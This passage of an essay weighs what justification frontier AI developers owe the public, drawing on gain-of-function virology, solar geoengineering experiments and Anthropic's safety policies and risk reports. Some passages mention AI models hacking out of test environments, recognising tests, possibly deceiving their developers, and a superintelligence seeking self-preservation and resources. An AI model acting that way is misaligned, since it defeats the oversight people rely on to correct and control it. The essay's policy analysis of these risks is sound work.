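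The 2013 framework already required researchers to consider safer methods, but only those that would answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani thought this was too narrow. Making a modified virus may be the only way to learn whether a few changes could let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, but there are many other ways to protect people from the next flu pandemic, including vaccines that work against all flu strains, faster vaccine production, and studies of single viral proteins that cannot infect anyone. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, similarly criticized the 2017 framework for overlooking how different experiments can promote the same values.

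A group called Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that research often has unexpected results, so its benefits are hard to assess in advance. That is true, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that safer research could have unexpected benefits too. Money and time spent on one project are not available for another, so a project's benefits should be compared with those of the best alternative. Defenders of the ferret experiments had a better argument, which was that health officials had used the results. Experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding viruses with features first identified in such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others.

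This condition matters most because people can apply it without agreeing on the probability of disaster. If a safer method offers the same benefit, even the tiny risk Fouchier estimated is unnecessary. Every other part of a justification gets harder to judge when estimates differ by a factor of 33 million. The condition also addresses the complaint of people at risk, who can reasonably reject a danger that nobody needed to create.

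For the same reason, Selgelid's spectrum is too permissive here. A very important aim can excuse a risk only if people can't achieve the aim without taking that risk. The judgment is harder when a safer method offers only part of the benefit, or offers it later. Lipsitch and Galvani accepted that a full understanding of how flu spreads would eventually require work with whole viruses. Someone then has to judge whether the extra benefit is worth the extra risk, which reopens the dispute over numbers.

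An AI company can make the condition easy to meet by choosing a narrow question, as the virologists could. If it asks how to build superintelligence safely, only work on superintelligence can answer it. The company should instead ask how to cure cancer or make poor countries richer, and then show that specialised systems, existing models or slower development would not do nearly as well.

### What a developer should have to show

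From these disputes it is possible to draw up a list of what a justification for building AGI must contain:

1. the risk, with its uncertainty;
2. the benefit, and who would get it;
3. the safer alternatives, and why they would not do;
4. the precautions;
5. an independent review;
6. the conditions for stopping.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, reached several of the same requirements by thinking about the Manhattan Project. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposed eight principles. The first two are that people making decisions that might cause a disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority and impose serious risks only on overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The other six are that people who think they are in a race should have an exit strategy, know how close their rivals are, compare the harm of losing with the danger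 of racing, try alternatives to racing, give no power to people whom nobody can hold accountable, and notice when they can no longer keep to these principles.

Lipsitch and Inglesby set a good example by publishing every input to their risk estimate, so Fouchier could dispute each one. A chief executive who mentions a 25% chance of disaster in an interview gives the public nothing to check. A developer should say how it reached its figure, which assumptions change it most and what period it covers. The period matters because the danger accumulates over many models.

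The benefits need to be assessed just as rigorously. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, because the calculation may be wrong, but that a tenfold margin might be enough. A 10% risk of extinction means about 800 million expected deaths, so the expected benefits would have to be worth about eight billion lives to meet that standard. Saunders says little about who should receive these benefits, but Selgelid's principle of justice addresses that question for people such as the farmer in Malawi.

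Saunders goes further than the virologists on alternatives to racing. He suggests diplomacy, recruiting a rival country's best scientists, and competing on safety and reliability. He notes that diplomacy is certain to fail for anyone who never tries it. He thinks governments, though not companies, might even sabotage a reckless project. But his principles don't include Lipsitch and Galvani's question of whether the benefits require AGI. A developer should address both the alternatives to racing and the need for AGI, because a company could have good reasons for outpacing a rival even if the benefits could be achieved without AGI.

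The quality of the evidence for precautions matters as much as the number of safeguards. Saunders ranks mathematical proof that disaster is impossible as the best evidence, though he thinks AI developers can't obtain it. It is followed by a theory good enough to calculate the risk, then a safety argument that scientists broadly accept and tests support, and then extensive tests that fail to find dangerous abilities. The weakest kinds include "vibes", which come last, and a patch that stops one known kind of misbehaviour without explaining it. He considers such a patch unacceptable for catastrophic risks because similar faults may remain.

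Virology's history shows why reviewers need independence and the power to choose what they review. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (2025), Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, who had served on federal review boards, observe that the 2025 order made institutions' own committees central to identifying dangerous research. A scientist who wrongly thinks a project is harmless may never submit it for review. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by letting the outside body audit up to a quarter of the projects researchers have declared safe. AI evaluators would similarly need access to models that the company considers harmless. Saunders adds that people who have spent years building something, or making it safe, are badly placed to see its dangers. He was uneasy that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule its internal safety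 advisers.

The 2026 policy is strictest about stopping work. A scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists and their institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such work. Saunders wants AI companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing, such as a comfortable lead over their rivals. He doesn't expect them to stop all work. They could switch from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable. But his proposal lacks the policy's deadline and penalty, so a company could revise its conditions when they become inconvenient.

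### The burden of proof

If experts cannot agree on the probability of a catastrophe, somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue against basing policy on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow, because AI does much better on tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient.

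Häggström argues the opposing case. Human brains are probably far from the highest possible intelligence, because evolution is an imperfect designer, and information can be processed without a brain. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been growing exponentially. A superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. He admits that the timing is open to reasonable debate, but if he is right about the rest, a policy that waits for clear signs of superintelligence may come too late.

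The claim that organisations change slowly is more convincing about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Hospitals must adopt a medical AI before it can cure anyone, but an AI can break into computer networks without their owners adopting it. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, the benefits of AGI will also arrive slowly, and developers have less reason to hurry. The resilience all three recommend would help in many disasters short of extinction, so governments can pursue it whoever is right about superintelligence.

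A regulator also cannot simply adopt the lower estimate when people disagree about the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk of extinction is one in a million, and a 10% chance that the risk is 10%. Her overall estimate should be just over 1%. She would have to be 99.9% sure that the sceptics were right to bring it down to about 1 in 10,000.

This reasoning could let anyone block a project by inventing a frightening estimate. Critics should therefore first have to describe a plausible route to disaster and give some evidence for it. Critics of the ferret experiments had records of laboratory infections. Those who criticize AI developers cannot cite a past extinction, but they can cite warnings from the developers' own senior staff and cases of models breaking out of test environments. That is enough to shift the burden of proof to the developers,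 who know the most about their systems, control the pace and stand to profit.

The Manhattan Project's study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere shows what meeting this burden could look like. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues asked whether an explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread across the Earth. They found that the hot gas would always lose more energy as radiation than fusion released, so the reaction would die out. Yet their 1946 report ended by warning of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

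Saunders believes that calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt, before the first test, that it would not end the world. He could have accepted the test on that evidence, but he thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. Häggström is more troubled by the doubts that remained. He sees similar doubts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources but called for further research.

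The physicists knew the relevant laws well enough to calculate that disaster would not happen, even on assumptions that favoured it. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligence would do, and testing a less capable model is a poor substitute because its successor may behave differently. Nobody should copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy, but its physicists set a higher standard of evidence than any developer can yet meet for superintelligence.

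### Who controls the money

The comparison with virology fails when it comes to enforcing these requirements. When the Obama administration paused gain-of-function research in 2014, the National Institutes of Health identified about 18 projects it funded that might be affected, and it could withhold their money. A virologist who wants a federal grant must write a justification and wait for an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to apply to a public funder before training a model, so no official can reject an inadequate justification.

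Even in virology, this power has never covered privately funded research. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy and its predecessors applied only to government-funded research, and that extending them would take new regulations or legislation. Under the 2026 policy, a group of officials will consider further action on privately funded work. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous experiments funded by others, but institutions without such money are only encouraged to follow similar rules. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list.

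A gap in the rules allows some virology research to be funded without anyone having to ask whether a safer method could produce the same benefits. Frontier AI developers are normally funded this way. Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, none of whom had to ask that question.

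## Who must receive it: the dispute over geoengineering experiments

Scientists who study solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, have had to work out for themselves whom to ask, whereas a virologist who applies for an American grant knows who will read the justification. In the method they discuss most, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere year after year. One country could do this alone and change the weather everywhere else. Researchers have planned a few outdoor experiments far too small to affect the climate, and several were cancelled after arguments largely about who had a say.

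### Harvard's balloon

In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to send a propeller-driven balloon to an altitude of about 20 km, release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust, and fly back through the plume to measure it. Their first choice of dust was calcium carbonate, which is found in limestone and toothpaste. The Keutsch Group thought computer models of geoengineering might be making the technology look too good, and hoped the measurements would improve the models.

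The flight Harvard planned for June 2021, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the balloon's steering, power and communications, and released nothing. More than 300 other balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019, and the main danger from this one was that equipment might fall on somebody in a region where very few people live. The later flight would have released dust, but only a minute amount by natural standards. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, more than seven billion times the weight of the largest release Harvard planned.

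In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard's advisory committee to cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warns of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from developing the technology and using it across the planet, but doesn't mention any danger from the balloon. One of these risks is that temperatures could shoot up if people came to depend on the particles and then suddenly stopped spraying them.

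The rest of the complaint was about who had been consulted. Harvard had made an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), apparently without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish scientists or the Saami. Harvard had also appointed the advisory committee itself. Nobody on the committee represented Sweden, and almost all its members were American citizens or residents. The Saami Council refused to consider the first flight separately from the project's aims, because the flight was meant to make a later release of particles possible.

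The researchers had already objected to this view of their work in comments on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. They wrote that no single project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical, who should decide on it, or whether research is a slippery slope to using it. They were right that a laboratory can't answer those questions, but until someone does, researchers shouldn't proceed as though they had been told yes. Similarly, a safety report on one AI model may show that the model is fairly harmless without showing that anyone should be building superintelligence.

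The Saami Council weakened its case by insisting that research stop until there was "full, global consensus" in favour of the technology. That demand has the same problem as the universal veto that Hansson criticised, and it would also prevent experiments that might expose the technology's flaws. The council's narrower complaint, that Harvard had chosen a site and a partner before consulting anyone in Sweden, was stronger.

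The advisory committee accepted the narrower complaint. In March 2021 it recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, and SSC called off the flight, according to AFP (2021). Earlier that month, SSC had promised in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) to fly only if the test was "both legally compliant and ethically appropriate". The researchers publicly supported the suspension.

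The promised consultation never happened. According to *An Update on SCoPEx*, by two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. Harvard expected to reuse the equipment for research unrelated to geoengineering. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, attribute the cancellation to technical problems as well as public engagement, so the Saami objection was probably not the only cause.

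Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the advisory committee for part of its existence, thinks the committee started too late. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, she writes that the project had already been under way for several years, so outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought or even as a means of approving the experiment. She also quotes one of the lead investigators, who said that if they tried again, "we won't be open in the same way".

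Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes strong resistance to experiments that the public can see, while similar work advances out of sight. If only the researchers who announce their plans have to justify them, others will learn to keep quiet. The same could happen with AI companies. A duty to justify risks therefore has to cover secretive projects too, and someone other than the researchers has to enforce it.

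### A pier in Alameda

In spring 2024 a team from the University of Washington began spraying a fine mist of sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The researchers were studying whether people could make clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. City staff had given permission, but the organisers did not publicise the test because they feared critics would try to stop it. Many residents learned of it from a newspaper.

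The City of Alameda ordered a halt to the experiment in May. Its experts then found little or no risk, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let it continue there. The city's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives several reasons. The researchers had not told the city and the public beforehand or approached regional air and water quality regulators. Councillors also wanted more analysis of the health effects, and they disliked how close the spraying was to the public, especially young people.

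So safety mattered more in Alameda than it had in Kiruna. Still, experts had advised the council that the risk was low, and Bedsworth thinks the lack of a transparent process partly caused the result. The organisers avoided an argument about geoengineering in March, but they had it in June with people who now had a reason to distrust them.

E&E News' *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences* captures what was odd about the decision. Five councillors in a city of fewer than 80,000 people were a suitable body to decide whether somebody could spray salt near a public pier, but they had no authority to decide for the rest of the world whether scientists should learn to brighten clouds. They did not claim that authority in the reasons they gave.

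### ARIA's rules for consulting the public

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects about cooling the climate. A few involve outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out how a team gets permission for one:

1. The team shows that the effects will disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and that it will release nothing toxic.
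2. Before anyone confirms a site, the team identifies the people it might affect and makes contact with them.
3. Local people help to design the experiment. If the consultation is inadequate or too few of them support the experiment, ARIA puts it on hold.
4. Independent assessors examine the environmental and legal issues, and the team shows the community what they found.
5. An oversight committee of outside experts reviews the plan and recommends whether to fund it.
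6. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the decision. ARIA publishes the committee's advice along with the chief executive's reply, and explains any disagreement.

Shuchi Talati, a member of ARIA's committee, formerly co-chaired Harvard's, which Talati thinks was "created a bit too late". In December 2025 ARIA's committee backed an Arctic experiment in which researchers pump seawater onto winter ice to thicken it. The committee set two conditions: that ARIA confirm compliance with the law, including Indigenous rights under the UN declaration, and that respectful engagement with local communities continue (Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee, 2025).

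By April 2026 that work was under way in Nunavut, in northern Canada, and ARIA was also supporting research on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. Three other teams were still looking for experiment sites, and none had confirmed one in the UK, according to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026).

These rules give people living near an experiment far more influence than Harvard or the Washington team did, because weak local support can stop the work. They don't give anyone outside ARIA a vote on whether to have the programme. ARIA can reasonably answer that Parliament controls its budget and that a reversible experiment in Nunavut does not endanger people in Malawi. That answer is enough for small tests, but not for a decision to cool the planet.

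### A company with governments as customers

Stardust, a private company, is developing particles that reflect sunlight. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 and wants to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*), so its customers would not be the people living under the particles.

Selling only to governments counts in Stardust's favour, because it would leave the decision to use the particles with public officials, some of them elected. But one government could buy a product that changes the rainfall in a hundred other countries. Investors would also have spent years funding the technology before any government had to decide, and they would want somebody to use it. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, except that they do not need a government to buy superintelligence before they build it.

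Private money has made the question of whom to consult more urgent. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Iceland to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate, at a meeting closed to the public. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### The Oxford and Tollgate Principles

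British academics drew up the best-known rules for geoengineering research in 2009, at the invitation of a parliamentary committee. There are five Oxford Principles:

- Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
- The public should take part in decisions about it.
- Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results.
- Independent bodies should assess the effects.
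- Rules and institutions should be in place before anyone deploys the technology.

Under the principle of public participation, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Who is affected depends on the method. A country that stores carbon dioxide under its own soil may need only national or local agreement, but putting particles in the stratosphere would probably need global agreement.

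A strict reader of this principle could conclude that Harvard had no duty to consult the Saami about the Kiruna flight, because a balloon that releases nothing hardly affects anyone. But the Saami objected to the purpose of the flight. The Oxford Principles cover that objection only if the people affected by research include those whom the finished technology would affect.

The philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière proposed the Tollgate Principles in 2018 because they thought the Oxford Principles neglected "values such as justice, respect and legitimacy" (quoted in Jinnah and Dove). A dictatorship could regulate geoengineering, publish its results and set up institutions before deployment, and still shift drought onto its neighbours. Under the Tollgate Principles, the bodies that authorise major research and deployment must act for people in every country, for future generations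 and for the natural world. They must also consult those affected, protect basic interests such as human rights, and remain accountable at every stage.

A frontier developer might satisfy much of the Oxford list by publishing test results, admitting independent evaluators and waiting for some regulation before release. To satisfy the Tollgate Principles, it would also have to show that a body representing the whole world had authorised it to aim for superintelligence. No such body exists. Opponents can treat its absence as a reason to stop, and developers will call the requirement impossible, but governments are responsible for failing to create the body.

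### Wong on three kinds of consent

The Oxford Principles mention consent but do not define it. In *Consenting to geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguished three models of consent. People give explicit consent by saying yes. They give implied consent through their conduct, as a patient does by holding out an arm for an injection. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and reasonable. Wong observed that writers on geoengineering had mostly assumed that consent must be explicit, although the other two models were available.

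A developer cannot get explicit consent from everybody for a technology that affects the whole planet. It cannot claim implied consent from the farmer in Malawi either, because he has done nothing that could count as agreeing to AGI. That leaves hypothetical consent, which resembles Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject. But a developer who relies on it has to guess what other people would say, and has an interest in guessing that they would say yes. The Harvard researchers prepared careful answers about chalk dust and falling equipment, but the Saami Council asked why Harvard was deciding. Researchers who had only imagined the Saami's reasons might never have thought of that question.

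### Four rules for choosing addressees

Philosophers and political theorists have proposed several rules for deciding who is entitled to a say, and these rules can also determine who must receive a justification. They give different results for a small test and for AGI.

| A justification is owed to | Test flight in Kiruna | Building AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | A few people near the flight path, or everyone if the aim of the research counts | Everyone alive |
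| Everyone subject to the decision | People under Swedish law | Citizens of the state that permits it, or everyone if AI might end up ruling them |
| Those worst placed | Nearby Saami communities, and poor countries exposed to changes in rainfall | People with much to lose and little prospect of benefit, such as the farmer |
| Representatives of future people | Those who might have to keep the spraying going | Those born under AI systems that nobody can switch off |

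The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out a problem with including everyone a decision affects. Who is affected depends on the outcome, so nobody can list these people until the decision has been made. His solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For a new bypass, that would include far too many people, but for AGI it makes little difference, since a risk of extinction already affects everybody.

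Other theorists would include only people who are subject to a decision, because they have to obey it. This rule works for tax law, which binds residents and mostly leaves tourists alone, but not for physical danger, since a factory can poison people in the next country who never had to obey the decisions about it. An AI developer would like this rule because the developer commands nobody and could claim to owe a justification only to its own government. But if an uncontrolled AI might come to rule people, even this rule would include all of them.

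Giving priority to the worst placed has more support in the geoengineering debate. Jinnah and Dove argue that vulnerable communities in poorer countries have the most to gain or lose, although most of the research and rule-making has taken place in a few rich ones. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, the African Group said geoengineering might pose "existential risks to Africa and to the world" and opposed it unless there was evidence of safety and a global consensus. It is harder to say who is worst placed with AGI, because the farmer may gain least but the dying patient would lose most by waiting. The rule helps in deciding whose objections to seek first, but it is a poor reason to exclude anyone else.

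Future people can take part only through representatives. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. These representatives cannot consult the people they represent, and both sides in the AI debate claim to speak for future people. A commissioner could still ask whether a decision leaves later generations able to change course. Geoengineering might force them to keep spraying to avoid a sudden rise in temperature, and a permanent loss of control to AI would leave them unable to change course.

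For AGI, the best starting point is everyone affected, because everyone's survival is at stake. The other rules mainly help organise the task. Governments can act for people subject to their laws, but they represent those people imperfectly. After an American start-up released particles in Mexico, the Mexican government banned large-scale solar geoengineering in January 2023, citing a lack of consultation. Yet early research that Jinnah and Dove cite found the Mexican public more open to the idea than people in the United States and Britain.

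Recipients also need to be able to judge what they receive. ARIA funded three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric particles, and none of the three produced an agreed set of rules. Countries that could not produce and verify their own evidence were unable to take part on equal terms, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). Malawi's officials would have the same trouble judging a 200-page safety report on an AI model. One remedy is to pay for independent expertise in such countries, as the Degrees Initiative has done in geoengineering by supporting more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries.

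### Whether telling people is enough

*When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) proposes that researchers and potential funders judge such experiments by their scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. These tests are sensible, but a team could pass all four without letting anyone else influence its plans, because transparency requires it only to tell people what it is doing.

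Telling people is better than secrecy, since they can then complain, organise and ask their governments to act. But if a developer owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, telling them is not enough. It must also find out what they would object to and be willing to change its plans when an objection is good. The Saami Council's letter mattered because an advisory committee and SSC had the power to stop the flight. If the researchers had owned the launch site and answered to no committee, they could have published the letter and flown anyway.

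This does not mean that every recipient must have the power to refuse. Eight billion people can't negotiate with OpenAI, but a body could hear objections on their behalf and make a company delay, alter or abandon its work. The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose could become such a body if governments gave it that power. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* rejects this kind of solution for geoengineering. It argues that no consultation could provide legitimate consent to such research, because the research would affect so many people, including future generations. But if that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could legitimately make other decisions with lasting global effects, such as continuing to burn coal.

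### When the duty begins

Harvard's researchers published a description of SCoPEx in 2014, five years before the university appointed the advisory committee. By 2021 they had a design, a partner and a launch date, and consulting people properly would have meant giving up at least the date. The committee concluded that governance should be in place "long before any research plans are finalized". Public funders of a British project in the early 2010s offered one example of this by making money for an outdoor test with a balloon and a hose conditional on the team passing five checks, which included consulting the public and considering how people might later use the technology. The lead scientist cancelled the test, partly because of concerns about a patent.

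But a duty can also begin too early. If researchers needed the world's permission to run a computer model, nobody would learn whether geoengineering was dangerous. The duty could reasonably begin when a step endangers outsiders, or when it makes a dangerous outcome considerably more likely or harder to stop. Under this rule, the Kiruna flight needed some justification because of where it might lead, but much less than spraying the stratosphere would. Disagreement about where research ends and deployment begins is also easy to exploit. In ARIA's simulations, states used it to protect experiments at home.

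AI companies can exploit the same uncertainty, and their work does not divide neatly into small experiments and deployment.

| Step | Direct danger to outsiders | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Small outdoor experiment | Almost none | Yes, often within a day |
| Cooling the planet | Possibly catastrophic | Only slowly, because stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming |
| Training an AI model | Usually small while training lasts | Yes, if nobody has copied the model |
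| Using the model inside the company | Possibly catastrophic if it escapes or designs a successor | Only while people still control it |
| Releasing the model | The same, with misuse by customers added | Sometimes, if the company can cut off access |

A developer owes a justification before it trains a model that it expects to be dangerous, while it can still choose to train a smaller one or none. Training is the step that looks most like a small experiment, because a model can't do much until someone puts it to use. But training can cost billions of dollars, and a company that has spent that much will want to use the result. Its rivals may also speed up when they hear about the training. SCoPEx would have brought planetary cooling only slightly closer, whereas training a more capable model is most of the work of building a more capable AI.

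The comparison with geoengineering is most useful for thinking about how developers use AI models internally. Cooling the planet dangerously would require spraying particles for years, which satellites could detect. An AI model can do damage before the public knows it exists, as happened when models hacked their way out of test environments. Hubinger worries about AI systems that build more capable successors, and that work would also happen inside a company. If "governance before deployment" means governance before release, it could come too late to prevent a disaster.

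The company then needs a further justification for releasing the model, because release exposes people to misuse by customers as well as to the company's own mistakes. Outsiders can also examine a model most easily at release, which may explain why so much public argument starts only then. If the company offers a justification only at release, it leaves everyone's complaint about the earlier steps unanswered, much as many of Alameda's residents heard the Washington team's explanation only after the spraying had begun.

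### Training without a local public

Geoengineering differs from AI in one important way, because an outdoor experiment takes place at a particular site. SCoPEx needed a launch site, and the Saami, who lived nearby, already had a council that knew how to object. The city of Alameda was the Hornet's landlord and could enforce the lease. Neither the council nor the city had authority over the future of geoengineering, but each could make researchers explain themselves.

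A company can train an AI model in one data centre or several, and the neighbours of each may object to the noise, electricity demand or water use. They may have good grounds to oppose planning permission. But a family beside the data centre faces no greater risk of extinction than the farmer in Malawi. If the neighbours win, the company can build somewhere else, and the family and the farmer will face the same risk as before. If the neighbours welcome the jobs and tax revenue, their consent covers the building but doesn't show whether the rest of the world accepts the model being trained inside it.

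## What frontier developers now offer as justification

Frontier developers publish safety documents online, where both the farmer in Malawi and the family beside the data centre can read them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had one. Developers also publish a system card with each major model that describes how they tested it. In 2026 Anthropic added risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models as a group.

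### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind to promising the public a justification. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to state whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

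The rules are stricter if Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and points to its rivals to justify its own part in it. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to get governments to act. These requirements make it harder to invoke rivals casually, but the trust is not a fully independent check because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule it.

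Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 explains its reasoning in unusual detail. It argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and that a model severely misaligned in most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such a model did exist, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to stop the model from causing a catastrophe, so most of the reassurance depends on there being no such model. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good test results less reassuring.

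Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but its opinion is poor evidence about whether it is deceiving Anthropic.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, over eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But readers of the February report had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, and no outsider could have known.

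A risk report covers the models Anthropic has on a particular date. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% mostly concerns future systems, so a "low" rating for the models of July 2026 does not contradict it. Even an entirely convincing risk report would not give the farmer a reason for the attempt to build superintelligence.

Anthropic describes the benefits more fully in its Public Benefit Report (2026), where it writes that it owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". Claude has helped the World Health Organization's Africa office write reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that of more than 6,000 women who came in for prenatal care, only 1,762 gave birth with a health worker present.

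These benefits are real, and some of them reach people about as poor as the farmer. But existing models produced them, so they are a good argument for getting today's AI into more clinics but weak evidence that anyone needs superintelligence.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment was stronger until February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before the company had adequate protections.

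Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February. It repeated the argument from rivals, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

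Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. It has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless company, when the danger would be greatest.

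The conditions also put the burden of proof on the case for delay, which is odd. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. Because companies keep their work secret, Anthropic will often have neither, and its policy then lets it continue. People at risk would be safer if Anthropic had to prove that a delay would be useless.

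Critics such as the signers of the MisAnthropic Statement say the change weakened a safety pledge. A defender can answer that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little, and that admitting this in advance is more honest. It would be odd to prefer a false promise, but Anthropic could have kept the commitment and added a narrow exception for the situation it feared. People who never agreed to the risk could then at least have pointed to that promise and asked whether Anthropic was keeping it.

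One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, probably because of automation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it said the model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the announcement is about the company's overall progress.

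At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic commits itself to less, such as monitoring all its important AI development work, and says it cannot alone make "guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

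Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can therefore hold back on its own even if it has not promised to. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. But it is also free to resume, and a pause in general release does not by itself stop training or internal use. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current.

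### Amodei's reasons for continuing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives his reasons for building advanced AI at all (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers work and how well societies govern them, so he objects to treating AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He also expects great benefits for medicine, science and poor countries, and believes that a careful company can push others to be careful too.

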